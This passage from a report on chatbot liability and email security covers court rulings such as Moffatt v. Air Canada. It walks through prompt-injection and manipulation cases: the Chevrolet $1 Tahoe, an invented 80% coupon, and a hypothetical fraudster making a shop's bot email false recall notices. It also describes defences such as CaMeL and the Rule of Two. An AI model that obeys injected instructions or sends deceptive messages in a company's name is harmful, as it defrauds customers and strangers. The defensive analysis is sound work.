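Meta blamed a bug. Willison (2026) considers the design more important and thinks the attack hardly counts as prompt injection, because Meta had connected the chatbot to a system that let it complete the whole account recovery. The attack does count under the broader definition, but the attackers did not have to disguise their request or find clever wording to override the chatbot's instructions.

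The hackers said their method failed on every account with multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides the password. According to KrebsOnSecurity, even a code sent by text message, the weakest form that Instagram offers, would probably have blocked the attack. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Black Lotus Labs, compared the assistant to human support staff, whom fraudsters have long talked into giving them access to other people's accounts. He expects many more attacks of this kind as large platforms let chatbots handle account recovery.

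### The McDonald's and Chipotle stories

Some widely shared stories about hijacked chatbots have turned out to be false. In spring 2026, posts claimed that people could use the McDonald's support chatbot as a free substitute for a paid AI model. McDonald's investigated and found no evidence that anyone had hijacked the bot, according to V8 Global's blog post *The McDonald's AI Story Was Fake*, which cites Fast Company's April reporting. The screenshots and videos were probably fabricated.

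A month earlier, a similar story had spread about the restaurant chain Chipotle, whose bot had supposedly answered programming questions. V8 Global writes that somebody had made the images in that story in Photoshop. However, Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* described the hijacking as something people were actually doing, and CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) added that Chipotle had since fixed the problem. Unless Chipotle itself confirmed the fix, it is weak evidence that the hijacking happened, because a bot that refuses programming questions today may never have answered them.

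The claims were easy to believe because the behaviour is possible. In Kaya and colleagues' experiments, sales chatbots with loose instructions sometimes wrote programs. But anyone can fake a screenshot of a chat, and the company may have the only other record of the conversation. A chatbot's email would be easier to verify because the recipient has a copy, and its DKIM signature can show that the company's domain signed it. However, only the company's logs could show that a chatbot wrote it.

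## When the company answers for what the chatbot sent

Cursor apologised for a login policy its bot had invented, and no court had to decide whether the policy was binding. The best-known ruling on the subject is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which arose after Air Canada refused to pay a customer its chatbot had misinformed.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page on the same website that ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied six days later, but Air Canada refused the refund. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used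 "misleading words".

The tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, treated the case as one of negligent misrepresentation, a claim for loss caused by a careless and inaccurate statement. The customer had to prove five things:

1. **A duty of care.** The tribunal found one in the commercial relationship between a service provider and a consumer.
2. **An untrue, inaccurate or misleading statement.** The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's policy.
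3. **Negligence.** The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate.
4. **Reasonable reliance.** Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the website less accurate than another.
5. **Loss.** Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare.

The tribunal gave little reasoning on the third point. Air Canada had provided no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the tribunal had no precautions to assess.

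Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for all the information on it. The phrase "separate legal entity" is Rivers's summary of a vaguer argument, although Schneier attributes it to Air Canada in *AI and Liability*. The airline's argument would have been weak even if a human employee had given the information, since employers are generally responsible for what their employees tell customers at work.

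Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The damages should apparently have been $20 higher, because two of the sums in the decision are each off by $10.

PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) overstates the ruling by claiming it established that companies are liable for what their AI systems state on their behalf. A small-claims tribunal decided the case on written submissions alone, and other courts do not have to follow it. Air Canada tried to rely on the terms of its contract but never submitted them, so a better-prepared company might have a defence that the tribunal did not consider. The decision also does not establish that the chatbot used a language model, and the conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT.

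### Rulings in Germany and China

A higher court reached a similar result in Germany. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company whose two managing directors are known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. The company's website chatbot answered yes when asked whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and offered an appointment, although neither doctor had completed specialist training.

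The court treated the chatbot's answers as misleading commercial acts by Aesthetify itself, under Germany's law on unfair competition. Aesthetify objected that the chatbot worked autonomously and had received only correct information. Eckert (2026) points out in *Liability for AI* that correct source material does not protect a company under this ruling. The court also found that Aesthetify had enough control over the chatbot. After the consumer association complained, the company quickly added an instruction to the prompt and a filter for the German word for "specialist", and the court saw no reason it could not have done this before launch.

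The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, and to pay €260 for the association's warning letter. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the two doctors as liable, but the order is against their company. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the judgment was not final in June 2026 and could be appealed to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. The judges did not decide whether a company is also responsible when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question.

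Two other German rulings concern parties who had not used the chatbot. A Munich court issued a temporary injunction against false claims about two publishers that appeared in Google's AI search summaries, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims*. A Hamburg court held the operator of the chatbot Grok liable for a false statement that an association received government funding, according to OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026), an AI-generated summary.

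A Chinese court ruled for the company. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) describes a man who asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions. It gave him false information about a campus, insisted it was correct, and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. He sued for 9,999 yuan. In December 2025 the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim because the promise did not express the provider's intention and he could not reasonably rely on it. The court also found that the provider had taken reasonable care by using standard measures to improve accuracy and displaying clear warnings.

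The Hangzhou court reasoned that a general-purpose service cannot check answers about every subject. A bicycle shop's chatbot covers few subjects, and the shop knows its own prices and policies, so the same excuse would be less convincing.

DLA Piper found no comparable US decision as of June 2026. South Africa had no reported case either, according to Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, in *AI chatbots and corporate liability*.

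### When an email binds the company

Ines might want Larkfield Cycles to honour the price in its email, not just compensate her for a false statement. Whether she can insist on that depends on contract law, which varies between countries but generally considers how a reasonable recipient would understand the message.

The first relevant doctrine is apparent authority. An employee has actual authority to do what the company permits, and apparent authority to do what the company's conduct leads outsiders to believe it permits. If a shop assistant gives a 10% discount against internal rules, the shop will usually have to honor it. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies the doctrine to chatbots because a company gives its chatbot an official role and customers cannot see the limits the company has set.

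Strictly speaking, software cannot be an agent in this sense because it is not a legal person. The Hangzhou court relied partly on this point when it refused to enforce the chatbot's promise. But US agency law generally treats a program as a tool of whoever uses it, so a company that sends messages through one is speaking for itself. This can lead to the same result as apparent authority.

The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that every state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that acts or responds without review by an individual. Under section 14, such a program can form a contract with a person or another program, even if nobody at the company knew of the terms. The shop's owner could not escape a contract just by showing that no employee had read the email. But section 14 leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary law and does not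 turn every quoted price into a binding offer.

Ordinary law can also release a company from a contract it made by mistake. In the US, a company can usually escape a contract if it was mistaken about a basic assumption, the mistake seriously affected the bargain, the company had not accepted the risk of it, and the other side knew or had reason to know of the mistake. In a Singapore case decided in 2004 and upheld on appeal, six buyers ordered 1,606 laser printers that a website offered for S$66 instead of S$3,854. The website automatically confirmed the orders by email, but the buyers had no enforceable contracts because they knew the price was a mistake.

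A customer could argue that a company accepts the risk of such mistakes when it uses a chatbot it knows is unreliable. That argument is strongest when the customer acted honestly and the promised price was believable.

Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* warns companies to consider more than these doctrines. An email that doesn't change a contract may still mislead a customer or cause a company to miss a legal deadline for handling a complaint.

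### A wrong answer about refunds

Suppose Larkfield's chatbot emails Ines that she can return any bicycle within 60 days for a full refund, but the shop allows only 14 days. She buys a bicycle because of the email and tries to return it after a month.

Her position is close to Moffatt's. She asked an ordinary question through an official channel, received a believable answer and relied on it. The shop's website may state the correct policy, but so did Air Canada's. She also has the email as proof of what the chatbot told her. Depending on the applicable law, she could argue that the 60-day period became part of the contract or that the shop misled her.

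Her case would be weaker if she had bought the bicycle before she received the email. The false statement could not then have caused the purchase, although it might have caused a later loss, for instance if she relied on the false deadline and missed the real one.

### A discount obtained by manipulation

In December 2023 a visitor to a Chevrolet dealer's website in Watsonville, California, told its chatbot to agree with anything he wrote and to call its answers legally binding. He then offered one dollar for a new Tahoe, and the chatbot accepted. HotHardware's *Airline Ordered To Pay Passenger Attending Funeral After Chatbot Lies About Fare* mentions this as a model "selling Chevy Tahoes for $1", but the visitor never received the car, and no court ruled on the offer.

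The buyer would have had little chance in court. No reasonable buyer believes that a dealer will sell a new car for a dollar, and this one had dictated the words of acceptance. His apparent authority argument would fail because his belief was unreasonable. The dealer could also have argued mistake, since the buyer knew about the mistake and had caused it. Section 14 would not make the bargain enforceable, because it leaves these ordinary contract defences in place.

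The owner of a small British business described a less extreme case on Reddit in February 2026. Hinojosa reports that a customer spent about an hour persuading the chatbot to offer a discount and raise it to 80%. The chatbot invented a coupon code, which the ordering system rejected. The customer still paid a deposit on an order worth thousands of pounds and put the code in the comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. If the post is accurate, the customer had several reasons to doubt the discount, including the rejected code.

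Smaller discounts are harder for the company to refuse. If Ines asks whether the shop can lower the price of a €900 bicycle and the chatbot emails her an offer of 10% off, she has no reason to suspect a mistake. The shop would probably have to honour the offer once she accepts it. To show that she had manipulated the chatbot, the shop would need a record of the conversation as well as the email.

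### A false message to someone else

The woman who receives Viktor's false recall notice never opened the chat window, so she neither manipulated the chatbot nor saw its warnings. The email came from the shop's real address and passed authentication checks, and people have good reason to take a safety notice from a bicycle shop seriously. If she phones Viktor and he cheats her out of money, the defences against a customer who exploited the chatbot do not apply to her.

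She would still have to establish a claim. The email did not offer her a bargain, so contract law may be of little use, and she would probably have to sue for negligence. If she had bought a bicycle from the shop, she could point to the kind of commercial relationship that created a duty in *Moffatt*. A stranger would have more difficulty, because many legal systems restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, and courts hesitate to hold one person responsible for another's deliberate fraud.

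The shop would argue that Viktor lied, not the shop. She would argue that the shop built a tool that let anonymous visitors email strangers in its name, without checking the recipient or the contents. A court would be more likely to accept her argument if the shop could have foreseen this misuse and easily prevented it. The German rulings on Google and Grok offer her limited support. They protected people who had not used the AI system, but from false statements about them, not from a fraudster's messages to them.

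### What negligence law requires after a warning

Negligence law requires reasonable care, not perfect safety. A California Legislature analysis summarises the state's general rule, which makes people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of "ordinary care or skill". In 1947 the US judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

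where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Courts do not usually calculate these values, but the formula shows what a warning changes. It makes the harm foreseeable and gives the company a reason to find out what prevention would cost.

Nobody has measured *P* for chatbots that send email. But *B* can be very low for a shop with a free-form mail tool, because a developer could restrict the tool to confirmed addresses with a small code change. Even a modest probability of a large fraud could justify it. Having an employee read every message would cost more, but a rule requiring staff approval could also be evidence of care.

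General warnings from OWASP or Britain's National Cyber Security Centre make it harder for a company to call prompt injection unforeseeable. A report from a researcher who has made the company's own chatbot email a stranger is much stronger evidence that the risk was foreseeable. A company that receives such a report and leaves the chatbot unchanged would struggle to defend that decision after a real fraud.

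The Hamm court reasoned similarly when it considered, as an alternative ground, what Aesthetify should have done. It reasoned that the question about the doctors' qualifications was obvious, that health matters call for particular care, and that the later repair was easy. US courts generally do not admit a later repair as proof of negligence, though they may admit it to show that a precaution was feasible if the company disputes that. Fear that a repair will look like an admission is therefore a poor reason to leave a dangerous function running.

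### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Some duties apply whether or not an email creates a contract or causes a loss. In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The article began to apply on 2 August 2026 (Morgan Lewis, *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules*, 2026).

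According to the law firm COBALT, a recent amendment to the AI Act, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed several parts of the Act. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, says that within Article 50 the delay covers only the marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before 2 August. EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus* gives 2 December 2026 as the end of that transitional period. The duty to inform people and the duty to mark content therefore both apply as of 5 December.

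The duty to inform people falls on the provider. If a bicycle shop uses a ready-made plugin, the provider is usually the plugin's supplier, but a shop that develops a chatbot and uses it under its own name can be the provider itself. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL puts the maximum fine for breaches of Article 50 at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under the AI Act, the maximum for small and medium-sized companies is the lower of the two amounts.

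Article 50 clearly covers the chat window, but it is less clear whether it covers a single email, because the recipient may never exchange a message with the chatbot. Guidelines from the European Commission (2026) explain which systems count as directly interactive and give chatbots as an example. If the chatbot also answers replies to support@, a recipient who writes back is interacting with it and should be told so. A simple precaution would be to state in every email that an AI system wrote it.

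### Personal data and unsolicited mail

If the chatbot sends a copy of Ines's conversation to the wrong address, the shop has disclosed her personal data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), this is a personal data breach even if nobody attacked the chatbot and Ines mistyped her address. The regulation as adopted requires the company responsible to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring companies to notify the authority only of high-risk breaches.

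The GDPR also requires companies to protect personal data with suitable security. A mistyped address may be excusable, but a tool that sends customer records to any address a visitor chooses is much harder to defend. The company also needs logs of what the chatbot sent and to whom, or it cannot determine whom to notify.

Rules on unsolicited mail mainly cover advertising. EU law generally requires the recipient's prior consent for marketing emails to individuals, with a limited exception for existing customers. A visitor cannot give that consent for someone else, so the shop could break the rules by sending a price list to an address the visitor typed. A false recall notice may not be advertising, but adding a promotion at the bottom would raise the consent problem too. In 2015 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled against a company that had put advertising in automatic acknowledgements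 sent to a customer who had objected to the advertising.

US federal law allows companies to send commercial email without prior consent, but the CAN-SPAM Act requires these emails to include a postal address and a way to refuse further messages, and it prohibits misleading headers and subject lines. A chatbot that writes its own subject lines can therefore cause a violation even if the body of the email is accurate. Confirming the recipient's address helps with data protection and consent, but a person who agrees to receive a copy of a chat has not agreed to receive advertising.

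### California's law on autonomous AI

Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, added by the bill AB 316, prohibits the defence that many people associate with Air Canada. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts gives the section's effective date as 1 January 2026 and calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

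A person harmed by a chatbot's email must still prove a claim against the company, and the company can present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. In a California lawsuit over Viktor's email, the shop could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted on its own. It could still argue that Viktor caused the loss, that nobody could have foreseen his method or that the plugin's developer was partly at fault. The foreseeability argument would be difficult to make if someone had warned the shop.

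### How much a disclaimer helps

Many chat windows carry a notice that AI can make mistakes. In Hangzhou such notices helped the provider, which had put them on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface. The German courts were less receptive. Aesthetify argued that consumers know chatbots make mistakes and check their answers. The Hamm judges found no basis for this and thought many consumers trusted computer-generated answers more, because they regard machines as less error-prone than people. They added that Aesthetify was unlikely to have installed a chatbot that its customers distrusted. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) reports that the Munich court in the Google case also rejected the defence that users could check the information themselves.

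These results differ partly because the services and legal claims were different. The Chinese case involved a general-purpose chatbot and a man with no proven loss, while the Hamm case was about false advertising on a company's own website. Mondaq treats a disclaimer as one fact among several in deciding whether a customer's reliance was reasonable. The disclaimer counts for less if the chatbot has access to the customer's account, answers without qualification and makes it hard to reach a person. Hinojosa goes further, arguing that standard disclaimers should not free a company from its chatbot's promises, because the company presents the chatbot as an official source.

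A specific notice is likely to help more than a general one. If the shop states next to the chat window and in each email that discounts are valid only when they appear at checkout, a customer knows where to check and has less reason to rely on an invented offer. A general warning that the chatbot can make mistakes doesn't tell Ines where to check the refund period. It could also be used against the shop, as evidence that the owner knew the chatbot was unreliable.

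The woman who received the false recall notice never saw the chat window and did not agree to its terms. A disclaimer in the email could reach her, but if she is worried, she may phone the number before reading it. Even if she reads that AI wrote the message, she may still believe the shop meant to send it.

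## Limits enforced by code

Software between the model and the mail service can stop Viktor's false recall notice before it is sent, while a disclaimer can help the woman who receives it only once she has the email. The limits this software enforces have to hold even in David C's worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to the model's tools.

### Five ways to restrict sending

The table runs from the strongest restriction to the weakest.

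| Restriction | What it prevents | What an attacker can still do | Cost to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sending tool | All email from the chatbot | Get false statements in his own chat window | They must save the answer themselves or write to the shop |
| Fixed text to a fixed staff address | Mail to outsiders and wording by visitors | Bother staff with needless notices | They wait for an employee to reply |
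| Template with checked slots | Invented bills, offers and recalls | Send true but unwanted information, if he can choose the address | Only questions the shop anticipated get an answer by email |
| Free text, only to an address the visitor has confirmed | Mail to strangers | Obtain a false offer or policy in the shop's name | They have to enter a code |
| Free text to any address, without links, attachments or extra recipients | Fake login pages, malware and hidden mass mailings | Send a stranger a false message with a phone number in it | They get no links to product pages |

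The order of the middle rows depends on which risk the company fears most. A template protects the accuracy of the message, and a confirmed address protects people who never used the chatbot. A shop can use both, at little cost for most small shops.

Removing the sending tool works only if no other software sends email on the chatbot's behalf. A button that emails the transcript, or a help desk that acknowledges new tickets by email, would still send messages in the shop's name. Instead of emailing the answer, the chat window could offer it as a download or open a ready-made message in Ines's own mail program, which would send it from her address.

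A notice to staff should contain nothing that the visitor or the model wrote. It can say that a customer is waiting and link to the conversation on an internal page that labels the visitor's words as such.

A template's safety depends on what can go into its slots, the gaps that software fills in for each message. A safe slot takes its value from a closed list or from the company's records. The model might choose "basic service" from a menu, for example, while code looks up the price. One free-text slot can undo this protection, as happened when scammers put a phone number in Dell's delivery details. Even the name in "Hello Ines" is a risk, because a visitor can enter a warning and a phone number as a name. The shop can take the name from the customer's account or leave it out.

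The weakest restriction would not have stopped Viktor, whose recall notice had no link, attachment or second recipient. Code could also search for phone numbers, but he could spell out the digits. Removing links is hard too, because many mail programs turn a bare domain name into a link. These checks are worth running on any free text, but they don't make it safe to send that text to strangers.

### Proving control of an address

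If a customer has logged in, code can take the address from the account, provided that the company confirmed the address when the customer registered it. For everyone else, the shop can send a code to the address and ask the visitor to type it into the page. The procedure has to run outside the model:

1. The visitor enters an address in an ordinary form, which sends it straight to the shop's server.
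2. The server creates a random code, ties it to that chat session and emails it in a message with fixed wording.
3. The visitor types the code into the form, and the server compares the two.
4. The server stores the address as confirmed for that session only.

The model has no access to the code and cannot mark an address as confirmed. With a six-digit code and five tries, someone guessing has a five in a million chance of success. A link in the email would be more convenient but less reliable, since the owner of the address might click it by mistake and some security software opens links automatically.

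As with help desk confirmations, the message must not include any of the visitor's words, and the shop must limit how many such messages it sends. Confirming an address also doesn't give the visitor the right to see another customer's orders.

Even if the chatbot sends email only to confirmed addresses, an attacker can still reach strangers indirectly. Suppose Viktor confirms his own address and persuades the chatbot to send him the recall notice as free text. He now has an email with the shop's valid DKIM signature, and he can resend it unchanged to thousands of people from his own server. The signature will usually still verify, because it covers the message but not the addresses a server delivers it to. The DKIM standard describes this attack, called replay. The "To" line would show Viktor's address, which might make some recipients suspicious. Restricting the chatbot to a template removes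 most of the danger, because a fraudster gains little from resending a price list.

### Permissions in Microsoft 365

The mail system can also impose limits, which hold even if the chatbot's code has a fault. Microsoft's *Send Outlook messages from another user* describes two Microsoft 365 permissions for sending email in another mailbox's name. With "Send on Behalf", the recipient sees who sent the message and on whose behalf, while "Send As" shows only the mailbox that the message appears to come from. Users can grant Send on Behalf for their own mailboxes, but only an administrator can grant Send As.

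If the bicycle shop gave its chatbot an account called "Larkfield website assistant" and granted it only the Send on Behalf permission, recipients could see that no employee had written the message. Most companies probably prefer Send As because it looks tidier.

These two permissions matter when a program signs in as a particular user. A program can also sign in as itself, with its own credential. If an administrator grants such a program the Mail.Send permission in Microsoft Graph, the interface software uses to reach Microsoft 365, the program can send email as any user in the organisation. A chatbot set up this way to send from support@ could also send as the owner or the bookkeeper.

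Microsoft's *Role Based Access Control for Applications in Exchange Online* describes how to confine a program to chosen mailboxes. An administrator registers the program in Exchange, the mail system, defines a scope that contains only the support mailbox, and then assigns the program the role "Application Mail.Send" for that scope. This method replaces the older Application Access Policies.

When an administrator grants a program permission to send from only certain mailboxes, Exchange adds this to any permissions the program already holds in Entra, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and programs. If an organisation-wide Mail.Send grant remains in Entra, the program can still send from every mailbox. The command for testing the new restriction ignores grants in Entra, so it can report that a mailbox is out of scope when the program can still use it. The administrator has to remove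 the old grant and then try to send from a forbidden mailbox. Changes can take between 30 minutes and two hours to reach the program, so testing too early may also give the wrong result.

An answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer forum points out that a program limited to sending from one mailbox can still write to anyone. It suggests allowing only specific recipients through a mail flow rule, a check that Exchange applies to every message. This suits a chatbot that writes only to staff.

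Microsoft Graph also separates writing a draft from sending it. A chatbot with only the Mail.ReadWrite permission can create, read, change and delete email but not send it, so it can prepare messages for staff approval. But it can also read everything in the mailbox, and support mailboxes receive password resets and login codes. The shop could give the program a separate mailbox that holds only drafts. *Mail.ReadWrite.Shared*, an entry in a catalogue of Graph permissions, describes an equivalent permission for programs that sign in as a user, which covers shared mailboxes and also excludes sending.

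### Permissions in Gmail

Gmail has no permission that lets a program create drafts but not send email. Google calls its permissions scopes, and describes the one for drafts, gmail.compose, as "Manage drafts and send emails". Google's reference page for creating drafts lists four scopes that allow it, and all four also allow sending. Another scope, gmail.send, lets a program send email but not read or draft it.

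The closest substitute is gmail.insert, which only adds messages to the user's own mailbox. According to Google's reference page, the function behind it does not send anything. A chatbot could use it to leave a proposed reply in the support inbox for an employee to copy into a new email. It is cleaner to keep drafts in the shop's own database and give the Gmail credential to a separate program that the chatbot cannot call.

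Google's classification may push developers toward gmail.send, because it controls that permission less tightly than gmail.compose. Google classes gmail.compose as "restricted", so an app that stores the data on servers must pass a security assessment, and gmail.send as "sensitive". This makes sense for protecting the privacy of a mailbox, because drafts can be private, but for a public chatbot the ability to send is the greater danger.

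Mailbox permissions cannot determine whether the company wanted to send a particular email. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says of agents in general that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised, so security teams must also verify on whose behalf the agent is acting. In the bicycle shop, only the code that handles the chat session has that information.

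### Conversation history, sending limits and logs

Code that relies on the conversation history needs that history to be unaltered. Kaya and colleagues recommend storing it on the server or with the model's provider. Alternatively, the server can sign each genuine message with a secret key and reject any message without a valid signature. The signature should also cover the message's position and the conversation's ID. Otherwise an attacker could leave out a refusal or paste in a genuine reply from another conversation.

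Limiting the number of messages reduces the damage a successful attack can do, and it makes success less likely because the attacker gets fewer attempts. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), which catalogues recurring components of AI agents, applies rate limits to both incoming requests and outgoing calls. A mail chatbot needs both limits because they protect different people.

A limit per visitor slows down someone who keeps rewording a request, but an attacker can easily evade it by opening a new session or using another internet connection. A limit per recipient protects the person whose inbox is filling up. New sessions do not get round it, because the server counts messages to each address across all visitors. The server should treat variants such as ines+1@mailbox.example and ines+2@mailbox.example as one address, because many mail providers deliver both to the same inbox.

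A daily limit for the whole chatbot is useful too. If the chatbot normally sends a dozen emails a day, the shop's code could stop it at 50 and alert the owner. An attacker could use up the limit and leave honest customers without emails for the rest of the day, but that would do much less harm than thousands of fraudulent messages. None of these limits would have stopped Viktor, who needed only one email.

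The chatbot can also send from its own address on a subdomain, such as assistant@chat.larkfield.example. If its mail service holds credentials for that subdomain only, the owner can shut off the chatbot's email without interrupting invoices and order confirmations. Mail providers may also give the subdomain a partly separate reputation. Some services accept an address at a company's main domain as proof of employment, which was the weakness behind the Ticket Trick. A bot that cannot read mail sent to the main domain cannot pass on the codes these services send there. But a subdomain does not make a false message less believable, since the shop's name is still in the address.

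Logs don't prevent attacks by themselves, but without them the owner may never find out what happened. Kaya and colleagues found that most chatbot plugins that copied text from a website showed the owner the visitor's messages and the chatbot's replies, but not the passages the software had retrieved. If a chatbot followed instructions planted in a review, the owner would see an ordinary question and a strange reply, but not the review that caused it.

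A useful log contains the model's complete input with its role labels, every tool call, the result of each check and the email as sent. It should include rejected calls, since a series of them may be the only visible sign of an attack in progress. The log holds customers' personal data, so the shop has to restrict access to it and delete old entries.

### Designs that separate text from actions

Restrictions on the email tool control what leaves the company, while other designs control how untrusted text can influence the chatbot's choice of action. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six of these designs and applies them to ten example systems, including a furniture shop's customer service chatbot. The analysis relies on reasoning through these examples and includes no measured attack rates.

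The simplest design is the action selector. The model translates a visitor's request into one of a fixed set of actions, and the results of the action never go back into the model. For the furniture shop, the paper suggests a list of requests that an honest customer might make. Software compares each new message with the list and carries out the closest match if it is similar enough. An attacker can still manipulate the comparison, but can only trigger actions that the shop has judged safe. However, the chatbot turns away reasonable requests that nobody thought to list.

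Context minimisation protects the wording of the answer. Suppose a visitor asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds text meant to get a large discount. The model first turns the request into a database query. Software then deletes the visitor's message, and the model writes its answer from only the query and the result. The query can still carry an injection if it contains free text. In a similar example about medical symptoms, the paper prevents this by requiring the model's summary to follow a structured format with no free-text fields.

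A third design, plan-then-execute, fixes the list of tool calls before the model reads any outside material. It suits a personal assistant, whose user can be trusted. As Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge, it does not stop injection in the user's own message, so Viktor could ask for a plan that includes sending his email.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, extends this approach. It uses two models. A privileged model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, and writes a short program to carry out the request. A quarantined model reads untrusted material, such as web pages or emails, but cannot call tools. Its answers are stored in variables whose contents the privileged model never receives.

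The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and tracks where each value came from. Before each tool call it can apply a policy, such as sending private data only to people entitled to read it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives the example of planted text that changes a recipient's address. The quarantined model might copy the false address, but the interpreter has recorded that it came from an untrusted document and can block the message.

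In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL in systems where a central agent passes tasks to specialised ones. They ran 949 test cases with planted instructions on each of five models. On average, the attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL in every agent.

Most of the reduction came from two older models. The rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1 and from 24.6% to 0.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Fable 5 started at 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 at zero. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks that adapt to GPT-5.5 might still succeed. They ran CaMeL without policies on tool calls, so the figures measure only the effect of separating instructions from data.

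The remaining attacks all exploited the boundary between agents. One agent put untrusted text into a request to another, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction. An extended version of CaMeL sends such text through a separate channel, and no attack in the test succeeded against that version. The same fault can occur when a company's chatbot describes conversations in plain language to a second agent that writes the emails.

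Systems with this protection complete considerably fewer tasks. On 112 multi-step professional tasks without any attack, CaMeL lowered the share that the systems completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. The extended version lowered the share by another 3.2 points on average. One difficulty is that the privileged model must write a program to process a tool's output before anyone has seen that output. The researchers had to add exact descriptions of every tool's output format to get reasonable results.

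CaMeL's main limitation for a public chatbot is that it treats the user's request as trusted. It would protect Ines from instructions in a planted review, but if Viktor asked for an email about recalled brakes, the privileged model would treat his message as the instruction to carry out. A policy could require a confirmed recipient, but the shop can write that check without CaMeL. If the shop instead declared the visitor's message untrusted, the privileged model could work only from the owner's list of permitted actions, which would make the system much like an action selector.

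### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test that needs no special software. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** It processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** It can change something or communicate with the outside.

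Under Meta's Agents Rule of Two, an unsupervised agent should do no more than two of three things in a session, which are processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example by having a person approve its actions. The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta but also covers changes that an agent makes without sending any data out.

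Meta's example of a public chatbot is a travel assistant that reads the web and knows the user's private details. Meta restricts property C by asking a person to confirm each booking or payment. That works because the user is confirming a purchase on his own account, whereas a visitor to the bicycle shop's website would be approving an email in the shop's name. Another of Meta's examples, an inbox assistant, suggests a better control, which is to let the agent write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft.

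Like the trifecta, the rule seems to allow the bicycle shop's original chatbot, which has no customer database, unless the owner counts the company's mail service as a sensitive system under property B. Counting it is safer, because Viktor wants the ability to send mail as support@. Meta cautions that the rule is not sufficient protection against spam, mistakes by the agent or misinformation in its replies, which are the main dangers of a simple mail chatbot. Meta gives no test results for the rule.

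### Two defences for chatbot plugins

Kaya and colleagues doubted that the makers of small website plugins would adopt demanding designs, because these require engineering work and add charges for using models. So they built two inexpensive prototypes.

UGCBuster helps developers keep customers' text out of the chatbot's input. Reviews and comments usually sit in their own containers in a page's HTML, so the program groups the page's text by container and asks a language model to look for signs of user-written content, such as usernames, timestamps or discussion threads. The developer can then exclude those containers or review them by hand. On three pages from each of ten online shops, it consistently found the right containers, with one false positive. It cost about five cents a page, so checking a shop with 35 product pages would cost less than two dollars. Ten shops are too few to show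 how well it would work on unusual websites or against a customer who tries to disguise a review as a product description.

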